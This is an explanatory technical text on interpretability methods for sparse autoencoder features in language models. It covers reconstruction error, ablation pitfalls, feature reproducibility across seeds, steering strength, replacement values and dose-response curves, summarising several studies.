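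Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the vector linear error and the rest nonlinear error. To separate out the features that a dictionary lacks, they compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a fixed sparsity, larger dictionaries had less linear error, while nonlinear error accounted for about the same share of the activation's variance. Because larger dictionaries learn features that smaller ones lack, they infer that these absent features sit in the linear part. They extrapolate from the trend to estimate that some linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary. The division into absent features, remaining linear error and nonlinear error therefore depends partly on extrapolation.

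Some evidence suggests that the linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error differ in kind. One SAE with about 16,000 features had linear and nonlinear errors of about equal size. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and the features of the nonlinear-error SAE were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better search for feature activations, using the same decoder directions, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

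For someone running an intervention, the error's effect on the model matters more than its classification. Engels and colleagues replaced the layer 20 activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy this restored. Each part restored an amount roughly proportional to its size, so neither is safe to discard. A larger dictionary can help when the concept is an absent feature, but large SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as small ones. The Gemma reconstructions were also about 10% shorter than the activations. If that shortfall were spread evenly over the features, an ablation that keeps the error would leave about a tenth of each ablated feature in place.

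### The dispute over reconstruction damage

In 2024, researchers disagreed about how harmful SAE reconstructions are compared with other changes to an activation. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction worsened a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction shifted next-token probabilities roughly two to four and a half times as far as the random change did. Gurnee called the errors pathological. On this reading, SAEs systematically lose the parts of an activation that the model needs most.

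The comparison relied on random directions, which are a weak control. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated it with a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They moved activations along the difference between two real activations, so the changes followed directions in which the model's activations actually vary. Against this baseline, the effect of SAE errors on the next-token probabilities was no longer unusually high. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) add evidence for why in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, where they found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions.

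The re-test removed the evidence that SAE errors are more damaging than other realistic changes of the same length. It didn't show that the damage is small, and Gurnee's measurement still describes what happens when a reconstruction replaces an activation. Adding random noise of the same length as the error would underestimate that damage, so measuring it requires running the model with the reconstruction itself. Giglemiani and colleagues also tried to build realistic activations by combining SAE features according to their statistics. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, but the constructed activations had no such stable region around them, so a sum of plausible features can still be an unusual state for the model.

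Lee and Heimersheim found that feature directions from sparser SAEs had more influence on the output, so a feature's measured effect depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

### Features that cancel each other

Ablating a feature by subtracting zd can remove more than one thing, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes features for which it does. In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values at a few token positions, often the first. These massive activations help attention heads direct attention to those positions when it isn't needed elsewhere. Because the values are so large, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied.

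An SAE can reconstruct a signal along PC1 with one feature that points the same way, or with several that point elsewhere and partly cancel. Suppose the activation is 100 units along PC1 and nothing else. Two features each have a direction with a component of 0.2 along PC1 and about 0.98 along a perpendicular direction u, with opposite signs for u. If both have an activation of 250, each contributes 50 units along PC1 and their 245 units along u cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. Setting one feature to zero removes 50 units along PC1 and leaves the other feature's 245 units along u uncancelled. This changes the reconstruction by 250 units, two and a half times the length of the original activation, while setting both features to zero changes it by only 100.

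Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't help, because the edit still subtracts 250 units of the ablated feature's direction. The output changes sharply, so the feature looks important regardless of its description.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, repeating the training from different random seeds. These were TopK SAEs, which here kept only the 64 largest feature activations on each token. They ranked the features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero inside the reconstruction, relative to the unedited reconstruction. A feature had a counterpart if an SAE from another seed contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the same direction. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features, which an experimenter would be most likely to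 study, had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features drawn at random.

In four of the models, removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average effect of removing the whole feature, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact. This fits the broken-cancellation explanation well.

The problem doesn't affect every model or every SAE. In two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. Delisle and Tan tried SAEs with a direct penalty on the size of feature activations, the type that Templeton and colleagues trained, on eight models. In all eight, these SAEs shared 95% to 100% of their top features across seeds. Such a penalty is much larger for two features at 250 than for one at 100.

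Massive activations also make the usual quality score for an SAE misleading. Let w be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Here U_total is the share of all variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and U_rest is the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An experimenter who saw only the first number would assume that the error was too small to contain a concept. Among public SAEs, U_total and U_rest are close for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For Qwen Scope, they differ by a median factor of about 99, unless one first drops the tokens with extreme activations.

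A simple repair is to exclude from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excluded fewer than 4% of the features in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recurred across seeds in the affected models. In GPT-2, the average effect of a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats of loss per token. Delisle and Tan then tested whether the new ranking found more useful features. They picked five features from each top 50 and patched those features' activations to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, but not when another noun did. Success rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen, so in most of these models the more reproducible features still did not control the grammar.

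### Whether another dictionary gives the same result

Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred from one seed to another. A recurring direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two features can have the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li compared the effects of ablating matching features in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another seed's SAE, using the one-to-one matching that best aligned the decoder directions overall. Li then subtracted each feature's contribution from the real activation, which keeps the SAE's error, and compared the two changes in the network's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the change from ablating the first SAE's feature.

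Li did this for 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% passed. In layer 11, 41% passed for SigLIP and 70% for DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. The settings differ in several ways, so these numbers don't show why one dictionary transfers better than another. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because no pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. But similar directions were not enough for a pair to pass. In layer 6, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the cosine between their decoder directions and the cosine between their encoder directions both exceeded 0.7.

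The reason is visible in a formula for how much two features' contributions differ at the edited layer:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

In this formula only, c is the cosine between the decoder directions. ρ measures how closely the two features' activations track each other across image patches (1 means they are proportional), and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A layer error of 0.25 or less predicts a pass. For two features with nearly identical directions (c = 0.98), equal strength (r = 1) and ρ = 0.8, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.43, which predicts a failure.

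*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why dictionaries differ so much. Some concepts form continuous shapes in activation space, called manifolds. Days of the week lie on a loop, for example, and years lie along a curve. A few directions could contain such a shape. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many features each one needed to rebuild several of these shapes. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Each feature covered a small region of the shape, and the regions overlapped a lot. Most SAEs represented years with some features that recurred every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade.

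Different sets of overlapping features can cover the same curve, so two training runs can divide it differently and both reconstruct it well. Ablating one feature then removes a piece whose boundaries depend on the run. It may also move the activation off the curve, because the neighbouring features stay unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why steering through single features is often ineffective or brittle. In their steering experiments, they moved activations between the average positions of two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the output changed smoothly. This supports the claim that the model uses the curve's shape, but it doesn't directly test their explanation for single features.

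Splitting seems to explain only some of the failures in Li's data. If a feature in one SAE corresponded to several in another, a combination of those should reproduce its ablation. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each feature's contribution. The number of passing pairs rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 in layer 6 of DINOv2 and from 1,790 to 1,852 with the smaller dictionary. Among pairs with poor matches, at most 11 passed in any setting. These were small SAEs for image models, trained on 4,000 images each, and results could differ for a concept like the days of the week in a language model.

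An ablation always shows how the model responds to losing a vector, but that vector may be an accident of training the SAE rather than one of the model's own units. The result reflects the SAE's dictionary rather than the model's own units if no feature or group of features in a retrained SAE has a similar effect, or if most of the effect comes from exposing parts that normally cancel. In either case, the researcher has shown only that the model is sensitive to this particular edit, not that the feature matters to the model.

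### Checks on the edit

The baseline for a feature edit is a run that passes the activation through the SAE without changing any feature. If the experimenter adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, the output must match the original model's apart from rounding, and any larger difference means there is a bug. If she uses the reconstruction alone, any difference is damage from the reconstruction, which she should report next to the feature's effect. When the unedited reconstruction already reverses the model's answer on a prompt, that prompt can't show what the feature does in the intact model.

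It is worth running the ablation both ways and comparing each result with its own baseline. Both ways gave a drop of 4 in the example with the linear logit difference, but with the threshold unit, one gave no effect and the other a drop of 1. Such a disagreement means the result depends on the error, so the researcher needs to find out what the error contains before drawing a conclusion about the feature.

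To check whether the SAE's error contains a concept, a researcher can train a probe for it on the error vectors from some texts and test it on others, using a second probe trained on shuffled labels as a chance baseline. She should also test for the concept in the edited activation, because it may survive in other features. Suppose she ablates a bridge feature, but the model still answers questions about bridges and a probe still detects bridges in the error. The failed ablation is then little evidence against the feature's description. It isn't evidence for the description either, since the later layers may ignore what the probe finds. To test whether they use it, she can also remove the probe's direction from the error. If the answers change only then, and removing an equally large part of the error in another direction doesn't change them, the model was probably using information that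 the SAE missed. She should also check the sign of what the probe detects, because it may be the negative remainder of a feature that the SAE overestimated, in which case the ablation removed too much.

Repeating the experiment with a second SAE tests whether the result depends on the particular dictionary. Before choosing a feature for its large effect, the researcher should check its cosine similarity with PC1. She should then match features across the SAEs by their contributions on real inputs as well as by direction. In Li's experiments, the layer error wrongly predicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it can be computed without running the later layers. One of those wrong predictions persisted on new images, where the layer error was 0.18 but the output error was 0.45, so important results should still be checked by running the later layers. If no single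 feature matches, she can look for a group of features that tend to be active together or in place of one another. Bhalla and colleagues found that these activation patterns identified the features of one concept better than similarity of direction did.

Retraining an SAE with a new seed changes only the starting point of training. The new SAE still has the same training data and sparsity rule, so it may lack the same features. Getting the same result with an SAE of a different size or type, such as one that penalises large activations, is therefore stronger evidence that the result does not depend on the dictionary.

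## Choosing the value a feature is set to

Even with a correct edit, the researcher has to choose the value c that the feature is set to. The clamping formula works for any c, including values outside the feature's natural range, but a successful intervention at those values is much weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works.

### Why steering usually needs large values

Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature outside its observed range in the SAE's training data to get interesting effects. They expressed each value as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation in that data, applied it at every token position, and mostly used multiples between −10 and 10. The strength they needed varied from feature to feature. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

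Several of their striking results come from this range. At 5 times its maximum, a feature for functions that add numbers made Claude 3 Sonnet give 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2. At 3 times its maximum, a feature for errors in code made the model invent an error message for a correct program. At −5 times its maximum, the same feature made the model give the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

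A negative setting is always out of range, because the SAE's encoder never produces a value below zero. Clamping the code-error feature at −5 times its maximum removes its contribution and adds a large vector in the opposite direction. Running the same prompt with the feature at zero shows how much of the result comes from the removal alone.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed large values because they changed one feature at a time, while related features normally rise together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates ten related features, and each adds 0.3 to the logit for "bridge", for a total of 3. Clamping one feature at its maximum adds only 0.3, so it takes ten times the maximum to add 3. The extreme value then makes up for the missing features, and the feature's description may be accurate. If this explanation is right, clamping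 all ten features at ordinary values should have the same effect.

The feature may also have an effect at ordinary values that is too small to see in the generated text. If the logit for "bridge" is 5 below that of the model's preferred next word, raising it by 2 will rarely change what the model writes. Someone who reads only the text will see no effect until the increase exceeds 5, while measuring the logits would show the effect at much smaller increases.

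Two other explanations count more heavily against the description. Some later component may respond to the feature only at values beyond its natural range, so the result would wrongly seem to confirm how the model ordinarily uses the feature. Or the vector may be so large that it also changes other features or overwhelms the prompt, and the description attributes the effect to the wrong feature. All four explanations could account for the same bridge-obsessed text at ten times the maximum, but they predict different results at smaller values and when the researcher changes the neighbouring features.

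### Thresholds and normalisation

Later layers contain thresholds that ordinary activations may never reach. Suppose a feature's maximum on ordinary text is 10, and a unit in a later MLP layer outputs 0.3 × (c − 40) when the feature's value c is above 40, and zero otherwise. Clamping the feature at 5 times its maximum gives c = 50, and the unit outputs 3. If that output raises the logit for "war", the model starts writing about war through a pathway that the feature never activates on ordinary text.

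Normalisation has a more general effect. Before an attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. If the activation has length L and the edit adds c units in a perpendicular direction, the new length is √(L² + c²). After rescaling, everything that was already in the activation has shrunk by the factor

$$s = \frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2 + c^2}}$$

If the rest of the activation has length L = 100 and the feature's natural maximum is 10, setting the feature to its maximum leaves the rest at 99.5% of its usual strength. That falls to 89% at 5 times the maximum, 71% at 10 times, and 10% at 100 times. These lengths are invented, but the pattern fits the breakdown that Templeton and colleagues saw at 100 times the maximum, since the model has little information about its prompt when the rest of the activation is at a tenth of its usual strength.

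At 5 or 10 times the maximum, the text may still be fluent, so the shrinkage is easy to miss. It weakens whatever in the prompt favoured another subject, so any inserted theme can take over more easily. Part of the feature's apparent effect then comes from losing this competing information. A random direction of the same length shrinks the rest of the activation by about the same amount, so it is a more useful control for the effect of shrinkage than for testing whether the feature's direction is special.

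### Neighbours that move with the target

The decoder directions of an SAE are not perpendicular, so adding α units of one feature's direction also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions, by about α times the cosine between them. Suppose the cosine is 0.3 and both features have a natural maximum of 10. Clamping an inactive target feature at its maximum moves the activation 3 units along the neighbour's direction, which is within the range the neighbour might reach on ordinary text. Clamping it at ten times its maximum moves the activation 30 units, three times the neighbour's maximum.

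Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether this recruitment of neighbours makes features easier to steer. They selected features that were active more often on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text, and kept those that shifted the model's next-token probabilities when clamped. For each feature, they tried eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and looked for the smallest that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 safety-benchmark prompts by 10 percentage points. They compared this minimum with how crowded the feature's direction was, measured by its average cosine with the 50 nearest decoder directions.

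Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally reached the threshold at a smaller coefficient. The rank correlation between crowding and the minimum coefficient was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55 over 73 features. In Gemma 2 2B it was −0.29 in layer 20 and −0.51 in layer 22, and in two layers of Llama 3.1 8B it was about −0.2. In Qwen3-8B, crowding had no relation to the minimum coefficient among the features that reached the threshold.

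To check the mechanism, Khan and colleagues measured how closely each feature's neighbours point towards refusal. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. This is consistent with the neighbours contributing to the steering effect, but doesn't establish that they do. The researchers defined the refusal direction as the average of the selected features' own directions, so a feature in the middle of that group tends to have neighbours close to the average, regardless of how those neighbours affect the output. A direct test would be to subtract the part of the edit that overlaps with the neighbours and check whether the required coefficient rises.

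A feature can pass a test of its description because of the features near it. If a feature described as "polite refusals" has twenty neighbours that all promote refusal, amplifying it will raise the refusal rate even if its own contribution is narrower, such as apologies. Comparing it with a random SAE feature won't reveal this, because the random feature has different neighbours. A near neighbour with a different description is a better comparison.

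Neighbour recruitment also causes effects unrelated to the description. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured such effects for 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B). The intervention was small, adding one unit of the feature's decoder direction at the last token. Duan recorded how consistently the logits moved in the same or the opposite direction across contexts (stability), and how many features of a later SAE changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits (collateral).

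In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features changed, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the feature's encoder vector and stability. A researcher therefore can't assume that an isolated direction will have few side effects in a new model.

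Duan then trained a predictor on some features and used it to choose others that should steer cleanly. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean scored 0.61 for stability, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be messy, and they also had less collateral. When Duan varied the steering strength in this model, the stability advantage held at 0.5, 1 and 2 units, but the collateral advantage weakened at 2. A feature that steers cleanly at a low strength may therefore lose that advantage at a higher one.

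In Llama, even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only 0.22, where 1 would mean that a feature moved the logits along the same line in every context. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, because the models, layers and SAEs all differ. But a low score means that a feature's average effect over many prompts can poorly describe its effect on any one of them.

### Leaving a curved set of states

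An edit can also produce an unnatural activation even when all its values are moderate. For example, moving an activation in a straight line between two days on the weekday loop takes it through the inside of the loop, where activations don't normally occur.

If the loop is a circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Wednesday to Thursday is 90% as far from the centre as the days are, so it is nearly on the circle. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre. An activation there has almost no information about the day, although each of its coordinates is between the values for Monday and Thursday.

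In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight paths with paths that stay on the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve, the activation manifold, through these averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one day to another and recorded the answer probabilities over 16 prompts.

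Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. In the four tasks they tried, tokens unrelated to the task became more likely than any single correct type of answer near the middle of some straight paths. Bhalla and colleagues saw a smooth change when they moved between neighbouring values, which is compatible with this result because a short straight line stays close to the curve.

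Comparing distances leads to the same conclusion without any intervention. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
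| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Clamping a single SAE feature also moves the activation in a straight line, so it can take the activation off a curve that several features share, even at a value the feature often takes. A garbled result is therefore weak evidence against the feature's description. The remedy proposed by Wurgaft and colleagues requires knowing the order of the concept's values and having enough examples of each, which is feasible for weekdays or ages but less so for sarcasm. It also replaces the whole activation, so it tests the representation of the concept and not any individual SAE feature.

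### When a failed test is a failure of tuning

Sensitivity to strength has led to a dispute about whether SAE steering works well enough to test anything. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the Claude results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs on all 32 layers with about 32,000 features per layer. The basic method worked in their examples. At a strength of 2, a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. At a strength of 10, a feature for regret and sadness made the model continue cheerful openings as sad stories. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

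Ronge and colleagues also found features that did not behave as described. Strength 0 in the table is the model without steering.

| Description and layer | Start of the text | Strength | What the model wrote about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis (16) | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| | | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health (15) | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | A margarita |
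| | | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 and 8 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics (18) | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | A hummingbird |
| | | 2, 5 and 10 | The American robin |
| References to coffee (29) | A sentence about a funeral | 0 | A coffin |
| | | −20 | A casket |

The feature in the last rows was active on the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee", and turning it down suppressed words that begin with those letters. Its activations were consistent with its effect on the output. Only its description was wrong, and the intervention exposed the error.

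The tennis result is weaker evidence of a problem. Ronge and colleagues sampled their continuations with one fixed random seed and at a moderate temperature, which means the model sometimes chooses a less likely word. Under these conditions, a small edit can change the sport from baseball to soccer even if the edit is unrelated to soccer. The logit for "tennis" at a strength of 1 would show whether the feature was already pushing the model toward tennis. An edit of the same length in a random direction would show how easily the sport changes regardless of the feature.

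Tea is harder to explain. It might come from neighbouring features for hot drinks or health, but nobody has tested this. The syntax began to break down at 8, so the useful range for this feature was narrow. The pigeon feature is the clearest failure of the four, because the model kept naming the robin at three strengths. But the feature's description is an odd combination, so the label may be the problem here too.

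These strengths multiply the feature's decoder direction, not its maximum, so a strength of 5 here is not equivalent to "5 times the maximum" in the Claude experiments. The strengths alone don't show which of these edits were outside the natural range. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases to show that failures are easy to find, and did not estimate how common they are. They argue that even a few such failures are a concern if steering is to serve as a safety tool. They also criticise an earlier Anthropic test in which strengths between −5 and 5 barely changed a model's scores on a knowledge benchmark. The scores would also stay the same if the steering had little effect on anything.

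Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide the main evidence that poor steering can result from choosing the wrong features and strengths. They returned to AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE steering had done worse than simple baselines, and used SAEs for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They matched features to the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, instead of relying on descriptions written by a language model. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and few others. They also required the feature to affect the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

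For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamping strengths from 100 to 575, with 20 instructions at each strength. GPT-4o rated how well the text expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction. The original benchmark used one strength for all features, but Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate one for each feature. They chose it using some of the instructions and scored it on the others, so that a lucky result at one strength would not inflate the score.

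The selected features performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but worse than simply asking the model to mention the concept. This result supports a more limited version of the subtitle's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The study also changed the features and the strength together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tuning the strength. It provides little evidence about typical features, because it kept only the most promising ones.

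Templeton and colleagues had made a small comparison of this kind, using steering vectors built from one or two examples of a concept and tuning each vector's strength by hand. Features steered usefully in five cases where these vectors did not, and the two methods worked about equally well in two others. But they had picked all seven cases because feature steering already worked in them.

Failure at one or two strengths is weak evidence against a feature's description, because the right strength differs between features and the useful range can be narrow. If an intervention succeeds at the best of twenty strengths, that is good evidence that the feature can produce the concept. It is not yet evidence that the model ordinarily uses the feature that way, since a search for the best-rated text can select a strength outside the feature's natural range.

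### Which value to use when removing a feature

Ablating a feature also requires choosing a value to replace its original value, and the usual choices remove different things.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it puts in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | The whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every input | Absence, even where the context implies presence |
| Mean | The differences between inputs | An average that may occur on no input |
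| Resampled value | The link between the feature and the current text | A real value that may be wrong for this text |
| Optimal constant | The differences between inputs | The constant that harms the task least |

Zero is usually the natural choice for an SAE feature. Nearly all features are at zero on any given token, so later layers constantly receive activations without any particular feature.

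Setting a feature to zero may give later layers a combination of activations that they never receive when the model processes real text. Suppose that whenever the features for San Francisco, suspension bridges and the colour orange are all active, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a value between 5 and 9. Setting it to zero while the other three stay active creates a combination that no text produces. The model might react to that unusual combination, and the researcher would mistake the reaction for the effect of removing the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

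Some features are also rarely at zero. Ronge and colleagues found several that were active on more than 90% of tokens, including one described as references to climate change that was active on almost 97%. Suppose such a feature stays between 5.5 and 6.5 on nearly all text. Later layers may depend on this nearly constant value of 6, much as they depend on their own constant terms. Setting the feature to zero removes that constant and could damage the output on every subject, which would make the feature look important without supporting its description. Replacing the feature's value with its mean keeps the constant and removes only the variation between texts.

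Setting a sparse feature to its mean can give it a value it never normally takes. If a feature is 8 on 5% of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.4, so the edit adds a small amount of the feature to the 95% of tokens where it was absent. When a concept lies on a curve, the mean can be even further from any real state. For example, the seven weekdays lie on a loop, and their average is its centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

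Resampling avoids impossible values by using the feature's activation on another input. For the sparse feature above, a randomly chosen token would give zero 19 times out of 20, so resampling is usually the same as setting the feature to zero. The remaining draws insert a strong bridge signal into a text about something else, so the resulting damage comes from both losing correct information and adding false information. Researchers can choose the other input deliberately, for example by replacing "Golden Gate Bridge" with "Brooklyn Bridge" in the same sentence. This keeps most of the context the same, but the experiment then measures the difference between two bridges and won't show an effect that both sentences share.

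Optimal ablation searches for the constant a* that leaves the model's average loss on the task as low as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,L(x;\, f = a)\,\right]$$

Here L is the loss on input x when the feature has the value a. No other constant, including zero and the mean, can give a lower average loss than a*. Random resampling can't either, because its expected loss is an average over constants that are each no better than a*. If setting a feature to zero raises the loss by 0.5 and the optimal constant raises it by 0.1, then 0.4 of the increase came from choosing zero. The remaining 0.1 comes from not letting the feature vary with the input. The drawback is that the search ignores the feature's natural range, so it may return an unusual value that happens to help the task.

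The choice of replacement value also affects tests of circuits, which are groups of components that are supposed to perform one task. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that this score was highly sensitive to how the ablation was done, including whether the replacement was a mean or a value from another prompt, and whether researchers replaced whole components or the connections between them. When the replacements are means, the circuit only has to supply what differs between inputs, but when they come from another prompt, it also has to override the answer they push the model toward. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed the optimal constant as the replacement, and reported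 that measuring importance this way also improved the search for circuits.

For a single feature, it is therefore worth trying at least two replacement values that could mislead in different ways, such as zero and the feature's value in a matched sentence. If both have a similar effect, the result probably isn't an artifact of the value chosen. If only zero has an effect, the researcher should check whether the feature is ever zero in that context.

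### Running and reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve can distinguish between several explanations for a steering success that a test at a single strength can't, because it shows the effect at many values, starting with small ones inside the feature's natural range.

The researcher first needs to find the feature's normal range of activations. The maximum is an unreliable measure of it, since it grows with the amount of text searched and may come from one odd token. Ronge and colleagues found features with very large activations on the marker that opens every text, sometimes orders of magnitude above those on ordinary tokens. One feature, described as monetary values and financial information, reached 156 there. If that marker sets the maximum, even half the maximum is far outside the normal range. It is safer to exclude the opening marker and base the scale on a high percentile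 of the feature's activations on relevant text.

A researcher should also record how far each edit moves the feature, not just the value it ends at. Duan points out that clamping can move a feature in opposite directions in different contexts. For example, clamping a feature to 5 raises it where it was at 0 but lowers it where it was at 8. Averaging results over both kinds of prompt could hide a consistent effect.

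Here is an invented example with three features, all described as "promotes talk of war". Each has a natural maximum of 10 and starts at zero on the test prompts, where the activation has length 100. We measure the logit for "war" minus the logit for the usual next word. This difference is −5 without an edit. Feature A adds 0.2 to it per unit. Feature B works only through the threshold unit described earlier, which does nothing below a value of 40 and adds 0.3 per unit above that. Feature C has almost no effect of its own, adding 0.002 per unit. The final normalisation then multiplies the total by s. The table shows how much the logit difference rises.

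| Multiple of natural maximum | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Random directions (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Feature A has an effect at a quarter of its natural maximum, and the effect grows steadily from there. This supports the description at values the feature takes by itself. But "war" doesn't become more likely than the usual word until the rise exceeds 5, at 2.5 times the maximum. Someone who only read the generated text would see no effect within the natural range and might wrongly group feature A with feature B.

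The curve for feature A also implies that setting the feature to zero on a text where its value is 8 should lower the logit difference by about 1.6, unless later components compensate. If the two measurements agreed, they would be much stronger evidence together than either alone, because the removal starts from a state that the model reached without intervention.

Feature B has no more effect than the random directions at up to twice its natural maximum, but a very large effect at ten times. Testing only at ten times the maximum would have made it look almost as good as feature A. The curve doesn't show whether the sudden rise comes from a hidden pathway or from the absence of related features that are normally active with feature B. The researcher can test this by repeating the experiment on real texts about war, where those related features are already active. If feature B now has an effect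 between zero and its natural maximum, the open-ended prompts lacked the right context. If the curve stays flat in that range, the effect at ten times the maximum isn't evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

Feature C never does noticeably better than the random directions. At ten times its maximum, it makes "war" about five times as likely relative to the usual word, but the random directions make it more than four times as likely by shrinking the rest of the activation. Without that comparison, the feature's effect could look like a success. Random directions vary in their effects, so the researcher needs to test enough of them to know how far from their average a feature's effect must be to distinguish it from chance variation.

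The measurement can fail at high coefficients. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases typical of them, and compared this method with an independent judge. The two agreed on 78% of texts overall, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, where much of the output was repetitive nonsense. The researchers excluded texts that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had wording to which the unedited model assigned an extremely low probability. In layer 20, this removed about 24% of the results.

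Excluding broken texts is reasonable, but the share excluded has to be reported next to the curve. If 5% of texts are broken at one dose and 60% at the next, the remaining texts are not comparable, and the curve may rise only because different prompts remain. The same coefficient can also be a much larger dose in another layer. In Gemma 2 2B, activations typically had a length of about 75 in layer 22 and 188 in layer 24. Khan and colleagues estimate that their fixed coefficients were therefore about 2.5 times as strong in layer 24, where the output collapsed and the curve could not be interpreted.

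## Removing a feature when later components compensate

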